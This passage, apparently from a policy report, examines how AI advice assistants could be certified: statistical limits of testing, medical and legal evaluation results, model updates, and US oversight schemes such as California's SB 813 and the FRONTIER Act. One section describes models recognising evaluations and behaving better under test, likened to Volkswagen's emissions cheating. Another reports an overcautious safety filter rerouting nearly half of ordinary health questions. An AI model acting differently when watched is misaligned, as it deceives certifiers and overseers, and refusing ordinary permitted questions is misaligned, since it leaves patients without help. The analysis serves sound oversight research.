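Even these bounds hold only if the test conversations resemble real ones. Suppose 1% of users play down their symptoms, and the assistant gives a fifth of them dangerous advice. If the test set includes no such users, the assistant could pass all 3,000 tests and still fail in 0.2% of real conversations, twice the supposed upper bound. Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem.

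Small differences in a question can have a large effect on a model's accuracy. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 language models on graduate economics problems and found that adding an irrelevant detail cut accuracy from 55% to 44%. Real users often include irrelevant details, and they also leave out important ones. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that legal benchmarks miss what happens when people without lawyers describe their cases in everyday words, omit facts or start from a mistaken idea of the law. A model may then build its whole answer on the mistake.

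A large number of tests can also be less informative than it looks if they are based on only a few cases. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) reports on 960 responses from ChatGPT Health. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. But those 64 responses came from variations on four written cases covering two conditions, a severe asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors.

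When the researchers tested ChatGPT Health on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, it made no such errors in 128 responses. A certifier could therefore have reported a failure rate of 0% or 52%, depending on which emergencies it chose. ChatGPT Health did handle some urgent cases badly in the study, but neither rate measures how often it misses emergencies in general.

The format of the test also affects the result. In Ramaswamy's test, the assistant had to choose one of four levels of urgency and couldn't ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, used their own asthma case to test five other models. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in only 4 of 25 tries when it had to pick a letter, but in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 of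 25 to all 25. Two Claude models got all 25 right in both formats.

On Ramaswamy's own 60 cases, the result reversed, and models did slightly worse in free text. Six models chose an acceptable level of urgency 82% of the time in the original format and 79% in free text. On the four emergency cases, free-text answers recommended too little urgency half the time, compared with 17% in the original format. All of these free-text failures were advice to see a doctor the same day, when the correct answer was the emergency department. Many answers also told patients to seek more urgent care if they had certain other symptoms. A certifier has to decide whether advice like "see a doctor today, and go to hospital if your lips turn blue" is a failure before it can count failures.

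### How good is the advice?

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most recent medical evaluations. It tested consumer versions of three assistants in July 2026, putting 150 questions about breathing problems to each one twice. Specialists marked the answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

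| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically acceptable answers | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Major safety errors | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Not urgent enough, in high-risk questions | 8% | 16% | 22% |
| Consistent advice when asked twice | 94.0% | 89.3% | 84.7% |

These errors are common and large enough for a modest test to find them and tell a better assistant from a worse one. The estimates are still rough. ChatGPT's 3.3% is five answers out of 150, so the true rate on such questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 8%. A third of the questions were emergencies by design, so the rate in ordinary use could be quite different. OpenAI has also released newer models since July, including GPT-6.2.

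Safety results for one medical topic are a poor guide to results for another, so a single score for "health advice" would hide the variation. In *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication*, reviewers had safety concerns about 15% of ChatGPT's answers on straightening teeth and 62.5% of Gemini's. For questions about a painful bladder condition, *Safety, accuracy, empathic communication, information quality, and readability* reports that five chatbots gave unsafe answers at rates between 5.2% and 8.6%, with no reliable difference between them.

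AI legal advice has improved, but unevenly. A 2024 study cited in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* found that GPT-4 invented or misstated something in 58% of its answers about federal court cases. Newer models can do far better when given relevant documents. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), which tested systems that look up legal texts before answering, GPT-5 made no unsupported claims in several settings. But every answer one smaller model gave to a set of questions based on a false premise contained at least one unsupported claim.

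### What people do with the advice

People may not reach the right answer even when the assistant they are using can give it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read descriptions of a patient with everyday symptoms, named the conditions that might be responsible and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly web searches.

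| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with an assistant were no better than the control group at choosing the right care, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important facts. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but they also suggested wrong ones, and users were poor at telling which to believe.

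Cheaper tests that didn't involve real users did not reliably predict how well people would do with the models' help. The models sometimes scored above 80% on medical exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using them got the corresponding case right. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, the simulated patients did better than real people. Their results were only weakly related to real people's choices of care and unrelated to whether people named a relevant condition.

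The main objection is that the study is old. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models. Today's assistants may be better at asking for missing facts, so the exact percentages should carry little weight now. *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (The Star, 2026) also reports a point from Ethan Goh of Stanford University that people may talk differently about their own health than about an invented case.

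The point about testing holds up better, because a higher exam score doesn't show that the gap has closed. The gap also depends on who uses the model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model found the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. Medical students probably know better than most patients what to tell a model and which suggestions to ignore. A certificate for public use should therefore require at least one study with members of the public, and a certificate for professionals would need a different study.

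### Right once or right every time

In Bean's study, two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The assistant told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A tester who asked only once could have received either answer.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of inconsistency in 18 recent models. They wrote 544 simple questions in groups of four close variants and put each question to each model six times. From the results, they calculated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row.

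| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread evenly at random, it would get all 16 right only about 70% of the time. It does much better because it tends to fail the same few questions every time and answer the rest reliably. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and the other half from questions it sometimes got wrong. A certifier needs different tests for the two, because repeating a question reveals unstable answers, but stable errors show up only if someone happens to ask a question the model always gets wrong.

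Testing a model on a similar question often isn't enough to reveal a failure. When one of the better models failed in a group of four variants, it usually failed on just one. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, though the other three variants caused few problems.

These figures come from tasks such as counting mugs in a picture, not from giving advice, and the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. About three-quarters of the wrong answers involved misreading an image. On text alone, the top nine models got all 16 right between 83% and 97% of the time. But the basic finding probably applies to advice too. Xiao's results suggest the same, since even ChatGPT changed its clinical advice on 6% of questions.

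However, a model can give consistent but unsafe advice. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* describes a test with Japanese patients' symptoms in which the researchers reduced the randomness in a model's answers. The answers became more reproducible, but the model continued to treat urgent cases as less urgent than they were.

### Updates and settings

A certificate describes the assistant that the certifier tested, which may not be the one people are using. Xiao's team could see only the name on the screen, not which version was answering, what hidden instructions it had, or whether either changed during the two weeks of testing. The paper appeared in November, almost four months after the last test.

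A small update can change a model's performance substantially. In Kelly's tests, Claude Fable 5.1 got all 16 answers right 49.7% of the time, and Fable 5.2 did so 73.7% of the time. Updates can also make a model worse at a particular skill. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites research on eight generations of ChatGPT models, in which the rate of invented legal citations didn't fall consistently. GPT-5.1 invented them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. A certifier of legal advice therefore couldn't assume that a newer model was at least as good as the one it had tested.

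Businesses that build on a model can change how it behaves without any update from its developer, because they write their own instructions, connect their own data and choose how long the model reasons before it answers. In Kelly's tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 answers right 67.6% of the time at its highest reasoning setting, but only 35.3% of the time at its low setting. A pharmacy chain that chose the low setting to save money would offer a much less reliable assistant under the same model name. Instructions can also improve advice. Kopka and Feufel (2026) found that prompts modelled on how people make real-world decisions made language models more accurate about when to seek care.

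A certificate for the underlying model should list the settings it covers, and a business that goes outside them should need its own certificate. The certifier would also need to test the business's instructions, because an instruction such as "keep answers short and reassuring" could lead the model to omit a warning it would otherwise give.

### Models that recognise a test

Fraile Navarro and colleagues note that language models can change their behaviour when they recognise that someone is evaluating them. Suppose an assistant recognises 90% of a certifier's tests and is careful enough not to fail those, but fails in 1% of other conversations. In 3,000 tests, it would behave normally in only 300, so the certifier would see about three failures and report a failure rate of about 0.1%, when the rate in real use was 1%.

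Regulators have had this problem with much simpler products. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. American agencies approved the cars for years. The deception was discovered after university researchers measured the exhaust on the road and found it many times dirtier than in the laboratory.

A model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers cheated deliberately. Exam-style questions with lettered answers are probably easy for a model to recognise, but tests that copy the style of real messages, including spelling mistakes, would be harder to spot. The best check is to compare test results with behaviour in ordinary use, which is how Volkswagen was caught. A large difference would show that the test result wasn't a good guide to ordinary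 use, though it wouldn't prove that the model had recognised the test, since real users also ask different questions.

### The same question from a carer and a poisoner

For some dual-use questions, no examiner could mark the answer right or wrong from the text alone. For example, a carer and a poisoner might use the same words to ask which of an elderly man's tablets would be dangerous to take together.

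A certifier has to measure both how often a system helps people who mean harm and how often it refuses people who don't, because a developer can always reduce one error by increasing the other. Suppose ten out of a million people asking about poisons mean harm, and a filter blocks 95% of them along with 5% of everyone else. It would stop nine or ten dangerous people and about 50,000 harmless ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the ten could do. Such a filter might be justified for questions about biological weapons but not for questions about drug interactions, which anyone can look up.

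Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how large the second kind of error can be. The model had safeguards that detected requests related to biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the safeguards rerouted 243 of 500 ordinary health questions (48.6%) and that another 21 answers stopped partway through. Fable 5 answered whether high blood pressure can cause blue lips, but the safeguards rerouted the same question about low blood pressure.

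The researchers didn't record whether the older model then gave a good answer, so the figure may overstate what users lost. Anthropic had said that the safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions, which could also be true, because most sessions aren't about health. It later explained that it had deliberately set a wider safety margin than for any earlier launch. But a certifier that tested only for misuse would have given Fable 5 credit for its caution and missed the downside for patients.

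Random sampling is also the wrong way to test for deliberate misuse. If one wording in a million gets past the safeguards, a certifier that tries 3,000 wordings at random will almost certainly miss it. An attacker searches deliberately, and can reuse and share a wording that works. A certifier therefore needs skilled people to attack the safeguards, and to be honest about the result it should report how much effort they made, for example that ten specialists failed to get through in two weeks. Such a result doesn't provide a failure rate or guarantee that another specialist would also fail.

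### Which remedies would help?

Narrowing what a certificate covers is the most useful change. Suppose a certificate covers only warnings about 500 pairs of medicines that are dangerous together. A certifier could ask about each pair in 20 wordings, five times each, for a total of 50,000 tests that software can mostly mark. The tests should also include harmless pairs, so that an assistant can't pass by warning about everything. The certifier would no longer have to guess which pairs users will ask about, although it would still test only a sample of the ways they might ask. The drawback is that hardly anyone uses an assistant for only one purpose, so most of its advice would remain uncertified.

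**Expiry on update** keeps a certificate tied to the version tested, but if every small change cancelled it, developers would have a reason to delay fixing known faults. A better rule would let minor updates keep the certificate if they pass an automated retest, and require new studies with people only after major updates. The FDA does something similar for medical devices that use AI by letting makers get a plan for future changes approved in advance.

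The repeat tests would have to be large. A certifier would need to ask each version about 23,500 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that serious failures had doubled from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. It would also have to keep the questions secret, or developers could train their models on them. Kelly and colleagues published only about a fifth of their questions for this reason.

**Sampling live conversations** addresses the gap between tests and real use. It is clearly feasible for a narrow tool. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analysed logs of 116,890 sessions on a public symptom checker after the operator had removed users' identities. With a general assistant, the certifier would need to choose the conversations itself, because a developer could leave out embarrassing ones. People also reveal far more in open conversation than on a symptom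 form, so removing names may not be enough to protect them.

Suppose a certifier reads 3,000 random conversations a day out of a million. If the assistant fails once in 1,000 conversations, the certifier will see about three failures a day and can soon estimate the rate. If it fails once in a million, the certifier will see a failure about once a year. A log also records what the assistant advised but not what happened to the patient. The symptom checker's users said what they intended to do next but may have done something else.

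**Incident reporting** is better for rare and serious failures, because reports can come from any of the million conversations. It works only if someone notices the failure and connects it to the assistant. Courts do this unusually well, since judges and opposing lawyers look up the cases that a filing cites. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that one public tracker lists 2,203 court matters involving material invented by AI, 1,264 of them from 2026. Nobody checks a patient's decision to stay at home in the same way. Even the court figures can't show whether assistants are getting worse, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants wrote with AI.

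**Certifying the developer's process** is the only remedy that covers future updates. An examiner could check that the developer tests every release, investigates complaints and withdraws versions that fail. Alone, this certificate would have the same weakness as any management certificate, but it would be much more useful if the certifier also repeated some of the developer's tests without warning, as in Gujarat.

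These remedies work best together. The certifier can use a narrow test to set a baseline, live sampling to check whether the baseline holds in real use, and incident reports to find cases to add to the next test.

### Would an agency do any better?

A government agency would face the same testing problems as a private certifier. Three thousand tests without a failure would be no stronger evidence if the agency ran them, and its officials would be no better at telling a carer from a poisoner by their words. Models could detect the agency's tests as easily as the certifier's, and a model update would make either set of results out of date.

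The agency can get information more easily than a certifier can. With legal authority, it could require developers to record every version change, hand over random samples of conversations and report serious incidents. A certifier can write the same requirements into a contract, but a developer that dislikes them can go without the certificate or look for a less demanding certifier. For tests involving weapons, an agency may also have secret information about which details would help an attacker most.

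A private certifier would have the most trouble getting evidence of what happened to users after the conversation. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found four safety studies of such tools in real use, all of them on older systems that follow fixed rules rather than on language models. A health agency could arrange for hospitals to ask emergency patients whether they had consulted an assistant first and, with the patients' consent, to compare the advice with the diagnosis. This would find people whom an assistant had wrongly told to wait, including some who never thought to complain.

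## How do new laws divide the work between governments and private verifiers?

In most of the American schemes that appeared in 2026, private verifiers examine AI developers, and any government involved mainly decides who may be a verifier. The schemes differ more in whether developers must be examined and what happens if they do badly. California's new law makes examination voluntary, while Illinois's requires a yearly audit. A bill in Congress would add fines and emergency orders, and a White House accord relies on promises from six companies.

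### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. They argue that legislatures know too little about AI to write detailed rules, and that an industry regulating itself doesn't answer to the public. Each AI company would have to buy regulation from one of the licensed regulators, which would write the detailed rules, check compliance and compete for clients. The government could take away a regulator's licence if its clients missed the government's targets.

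Suppose a government allows AI assistants to give dangerous advice in at most one of every 10,000 answers about medicines. One private regulator might test each new version on known drug combinations, while another might read samples of real conversations and order corrections. If both methods meet the target, developers will choose the cheaper one, and meeting the target will cost less. If a third regulator attracts clients by approving everything, the clients' assistants will miss the target and the regulator will lose its licence.

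For this to work, the government has to measure the outcome without relying on the private regulators. It could do so for answers about medicines. In 100,000 answers, an assistant exactly at the limit would give about 10 dangerous ones, and an assistant twice as bad would give about 20. If the government acted whenever it found 16 or more, it would catch the worse assistant about 84% of the time and wrongly accuse the one at the limit about 5% of the time.

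Counting this way does not work for catastrophes because, as with a certifier's reputation, a clean record shows little before the first disaster. The threat of losing a licence would therefore do little to separate careful regulators from careless ones. Regulatory markets thus seem better suited to everyday advice than to catastrophic misuse, yet the new American schemes mostly use private verifiers for catastrophic risks.

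The threat to close a private regulator also has to be credible. If only two private regulators could examine the most capable models, closing one would leave half the industry without a regulator. Governments have faced this problem with auditors. After Arthur Andersen collapsed, only four large firms were left to audit most big American companies. In 2005, US prosecutors settled a tax shelter case against one of them, KPMG, instead of indicting it, and many observers thought the prosecutors feared destroying another large firm.

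Competition between private regulators could also push standards down, as it did among New York's emissions testers. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by supervising the regulators. The government would then need enough experts to tell good methods from bad ones, but a shortage of such experts was one of the reasons for using private regulators.

### The case for public evaluators

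In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Merlin Stein and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes, including ones from nuclear safety and the life sciences, to work out which parts of an AI audit a government should do itself. They concluded that public bodies should take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public supervision could check a company's management and security, and run tests that need only the model's answers.

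Their reasons are the scale of the possible harm, the sensitivity of the information and the high cost of checking what developers claim. But Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the US or the EU might need hundreds of staff for this work, far more than the FAA had supervising Boeing's certification unit.

Comparisons with other industries show how governments divide the work there, but not whether governments could hire enough AI specialists to divide it the same way. Brundage and colleagues favoured private auditors partly because they doubted that governments could hire enough. Both groups want a public authority to supervise private auditors, so they disagree mainly about who should run the deepest tests. None of the five American schemes below gives routine testing to a public body.

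| Scheme | Must a developer submit to an examination? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | Signed on 9 September; a state agency has until 2028 to set the rules |
| California AB 1405 | No; it sets up a registry of AI auditors | Signed on 9 September |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year, for major frontier developers | Signed in July |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Yes, for large developers of the biggest models | A bill in committee |
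| White House accord | No legal duty, but six companies have promised to hire auditors | Signed on 29 September; first deadlines on 31 December |

### California's voluntary verifiers

An early version of SB 813, from 2025, would have given private bodies much more power than the current version does. The state's Attorney General would have designated private organisations for renewable three-year terms. These organisations would have certified AI models and applications, and withdrawn certificates from any that stopped meeting their requirements. A certificate would also have helped a developer defend itself in court.

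Legislators then gave the Attorney General's role to a new standards and safety commission, described in an Assembly committee's July 2026 analysis. The final law dropped the commission too, along with the June text's plan to base the strictest standards partly on a system's foreseeable uses.

SB 813's final text still provides a way for the state to recognise competent auditors. California's Government Operations Agency must decide by 1 January 2028 how an auditor can qualify as an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that assesses the risks of AI systems. An applicant must show that it is competent and explain which benchmarks and methods it will use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has expert staff, manages conflicts of interest and can reach conclusions free from the developer's control. The agency will also set procedures for suspending or removing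 an IVO, for example over false statements, poor records or weak cybersecurity.

Developers don't have to hire an IVO. A developer that does can choose which one and pay it market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but the developer could still switch to another IVO if the report is unfavourable. Gujarat's factories could switch auditors in the same way under the original system.

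The law also sets no minimum level of safety for AI systems. One IVO could require an assistant to warn about 95% of dangerous drug combinations, while another accepts 80%. The agency could reject the second IVO's methods when that IVO applies, but the law doesn't make 95% the minimum. In a regulatory market, the government would set that figure and let the IVOs compete over how to reach it.

Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report covers the IVO's methods and any relevant changes to its funding or governance. It doesn't have to include what the IVO found when it examined a developer. If the agency uses all the time it is allowed, the first reports won't arrive before 2029.

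AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), it creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 expressly creates no duty for developers to undergo audits, although the article's reference to California's "new audit requirements" could suggest otherwise.

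Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, backed SB 813 from outside the legislature as its sponsor. Fathom said it could have qualified as a certifier under the 2025 version, so it had a possible interest in how easy it would be to qualify and how much legal weight a certificate would carry. The final law reduces that interest by making IVOs voluntary and removing their role as certifiers. Fathom's possible interest doesn't make the idea a bad one, since people who know how to examine AI will often be the ones who propose examining it.

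### Illinois and Virginia

Illinois went further than California, where a developer can avoid scrutiny by declining to take part, and made audits compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. StateScoop reports that the law requires major frontier developers, meaning companies that build the most advanced models, to undergo an independent audit every year.

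A yearly audit is better for checking a company's procedures than its products. If a developer releases a new model every two months, the audit could take place after five of the year's six releases. The auditor could still check how the company had decided that each of those models was safe, but any warning about them would come after their release.

Virginia's SB 384 ordered only a study of whether an IVO system would be feasible, although it has also appeared in headlines as an IVO law. It does not require anyone to designate, hire or become an IVO.

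### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the closest of the five to a regulatory market. Its duties depend on a developer's size over the previous three years.

| Developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 calculations | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any size | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and undergo a yearly audit of compliance with it |
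| Revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed IVO to judge whether the plan and safeguards are good enough |

In the yearly audit, an auditor checks whether a developer did what its plan promised, while an IVO assesses whether the plan promises enough. If a plan promises that two people will test whether each model would help with biological weapons, for example, the auditor would confirm that two people did the tests, and the IVO would have to decide whether two were enough. If they weren't, the IVO could tell the developer to promise more.

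An official in the Department of Commerce would license the IVOs. To get a licence, an IVO would have to show its independence from the AI industry and submit a plan of its methods that the official judges adequate. The developer would hire its own IVO, and the bill itself doesn't limit how often the developer could switch. Payment for the yearly audit can't depend on the result. The bill leaves IVOs' conflicts of interest to rules that the department would write within 180 days.

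At least once every six months, the IVO would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it will correct any faults, and the IVO would then have a week to give an opinion on the response. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. If new information undermined its earlier conclusions, the IVO would have to file another report within seven days. This last requirement resembles Brundage's proposal that a finding should last only as long as the conditions it depends on.

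An IVO would have the legal right to see unredacted records and interview staff, whereas METR's access to Anthropic depends on the company's consent. A developer that refused an IVO could face fines of up to $1 million a day. Officials could read the full report and review any redaction that they or certain state officials thought too broad.

The bill also gives an IVO a good reason to be candid. If a model it has verified turns out to be inadequately protected, the official must revoke the IVO's licence unless the IVO had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would penalise lenient IVOs, but only if someone discovers the fault.

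The outcome an IVO has to verify is also very hard to measure. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model will bring $50 billion in benefits and might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. At a 1% chance of disaster, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes, but at 6% the loss is $60 billion and it fails. Nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 6% one for an event that has never happened, so two competent IVOs could disagree about the same model. The test also allows a model to carry more risk if its expected benefits are greater.

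The bill sets fines for developers that fail to respond to their IVO's advice, but none specifically for rejecting a recommendation. It requires the department to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, so the consequences of rejecting a recommendation would depend largely on those rules.

The government would have far more power in an emergency. If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days and be renewable. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and deliberate ones could lead to ten years in prison. No other federal official, including the President, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure.

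Two details could make the scheme much weaker than it looks. The duty to hire an IVO begins a year after the department licenses the first one with room for a client. This avoids Europe's mistake of making notified bodies reassess devices before enough assessors had qualified, but the duty never begins if the department never licenses an IVO. The second weakness is that the department can raise the 10^26 threshold but can't lower it. As developers learn to train capable models with less computing power, some dangerous models could fall below the threshold, and officials would have to ask Congress to cover them.

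None of this is law yet. According to LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), six sponsors from both parties introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and the House sent it to two committees the same day. The page lists no further action.

### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies signed a much simpler accord on 29 September 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) reports that the accord has fewer than 400 words and four substantive points. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding".

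Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the signed text. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Each also promises to bring in an independent auditor or evaluator and to have an independent board committee receive the reports.

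The external auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls could get a good report if those controls worked as planned. The FRONTIER Act would require an IVO to assess whether the controls are sufficient.

The companies set dates for these promises at a meeting with the administration's AI task force in early December. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they agreed to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by 31 December 2026. They also promised to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and said they would "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. The companies may therefore hire auditors a month before finishing the standards that the auditors will check. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model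 safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The task force gives the government some influence, though not the powers of a regulator. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. In October it told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. A president can hurt a company in many ways, so the companies may take the warning seriously. But the accord sets no penalty, and the companies can't know in advance what would count as a failure.

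This kind of informal oversight also depends heavily on politics. On the day of the signing, Trump promised that the government wouldn't limit the development of AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who signed the accord, gave $25 million with his wife in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation doesn't show that OpenAI got easier terms, but it does show why outsiders would find it easier to trust a published rule that applies whoever is in office.

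### Who does which job?

The three schemes whose terms differ most divide the jobs of oversight as follows.

| Job | SB 813 | FRONTIER Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the standard | Each IVO proposes its own methods | Congress sets the goal; each IVO proposes methods for the government to approve | Each company |
| Choose and pay the verifier | The developer | The developer | The company |
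| Examine | The IVO, if a developer hires one | The IVO, alongside a yearly auditor | The company's internal team and its external auditor |
| Decide | The IVO gives an opinion | The IVO gives an opinion; the government decides on emergencies | The company |
| Monitor afterwards | Nothing required of the developer | New report at least every six months | The internal team |
| Publish the findings | Not required | Summary and redacted report | No commitment to publish |
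| Punish failure | The state can remove the IVO | Fines, emergency orders and loss of an IVO's licence | No legal penalty |

In all three, the developer chooses its own verifier. None has adopted the random assignment and central payment that worked in Gujarat, even though the FRONTIER Act would create an official who could run such a system. This is probably because few organisations can examine the most advanced models, and some will be better at testing for biological risks and others at testing security. A developer might also object to revealing its secrets to a verifier it hadn't chosen. The official could still approve each developer's choice and require a public explanation whenever a developer changed verifier.

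The FRONTIER Act would also require GAO to report to Congress every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are from the AI industry. These reports would give early warning of a shortage like the one among Europe's notified bodies.

### What supporters and critics want

Supporters of IVOs argue that private verifiers can update their methods without waiting for a new law. This helps when a test can become obsolete within months. But a verifier can relax its methods just as quickly, so the argument is strongest when someone else approves the changes. The FRONTIER Act requires an IVO to explain how it will keep its methods up to date, and treats obsolete methods as grounds for taking away its licence.

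The bill's sponsors argue for its narrow scope in Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Scott Franklin, a Republican from Florida, says it would cover only a handful of companies and spare smaller ones unnecessary paperwork. Scott Peters, a Democrat from California, prefers one national standard to a "fifty-state patchwork". Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat from Virginia, calls the bill imperfect and only a first step, but thinks it could pass.

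Technology trade groups have argued for years against a patchwork of state laws. If ten states each required a separate $2 million audit every year, a developer would pay $20 million a year, mostly for answers to the same questions. That is a good reason for states to accept each other's audits, but a weaker reason to have no state audits while Congress has yet to pass a national law. SB 813 already requires California's agency to let developers reuse similar reports where practicable.

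The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new audit, transparency or incident-reporting obligations on developers for catastrophic risk. It would probably override Illinois's mandatory audits where they cover such risks. SB 813 is more likely to survive because it doesn't require anything of developers. Newsom, who signed SB 813, has also asked for national regulation. However, a federal law that replaced state audits and then went unenforced could leave less oversight than there is now.

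Others want an agency modelled on aviation regulators. An airliner can't carry passengers until the FAA has certified its design, and after the two 737 MAX crashes the FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months. In 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar proposal to the US Senate for an agency that would license AI above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away.

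An aviation-style agency would differ from the FRONTIER Act mainly in timing. The bill would let a developer release a new model on the same day that it published its report on the model, without waiting for an IVO or an official to agree. Supporters of such an agency want each model kept off the market until someone has shown it to be safe. Their case is strong for a model that might help to make a biological weapon, because people would still know what they had learned from the model after it was withdrawn.

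But the aviation comparison also has weaknesses. Unlike a general assistant, an aircraft has one main job and a design that may stay much the same for decades. An AI agency as short of staff as the FAA was with the 737 MAX might also end up using private verifiers anyway. Its system would then differ from the FRONTIER Act's mostly in requiring the verifiers' approval before release.

Critics of the accord think it asks for too little. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Shri Narayanan, also of the University of Southern California, saw the accord as an attempt to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate,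 including in safety.

The accord may change less than it appears to, because the signatories were already taking some of the promised steps. Its most useful effect could be making those steps harder to abandon quietly, since a missed deadline would be public. Its text also allows for the steps to become law later.

### Would any of them cover bad advice?

Most of these schemes would do nothing about ordinary bad advice. The FRONTIER Act applies only to the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve help with a weapon, certain harmful acts by an AI without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

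If an assistant told thousands of people over a year that two medicines were safe to take together, and 60 of them died as a result, the deaths would exceed the bill's threshold. But they would be separate incidents, and none would involve a weapon, an AI acting alone or a loss of control. The IVO wouldn't have to look for the error, and the developer wouldn't have to report it under the bill.

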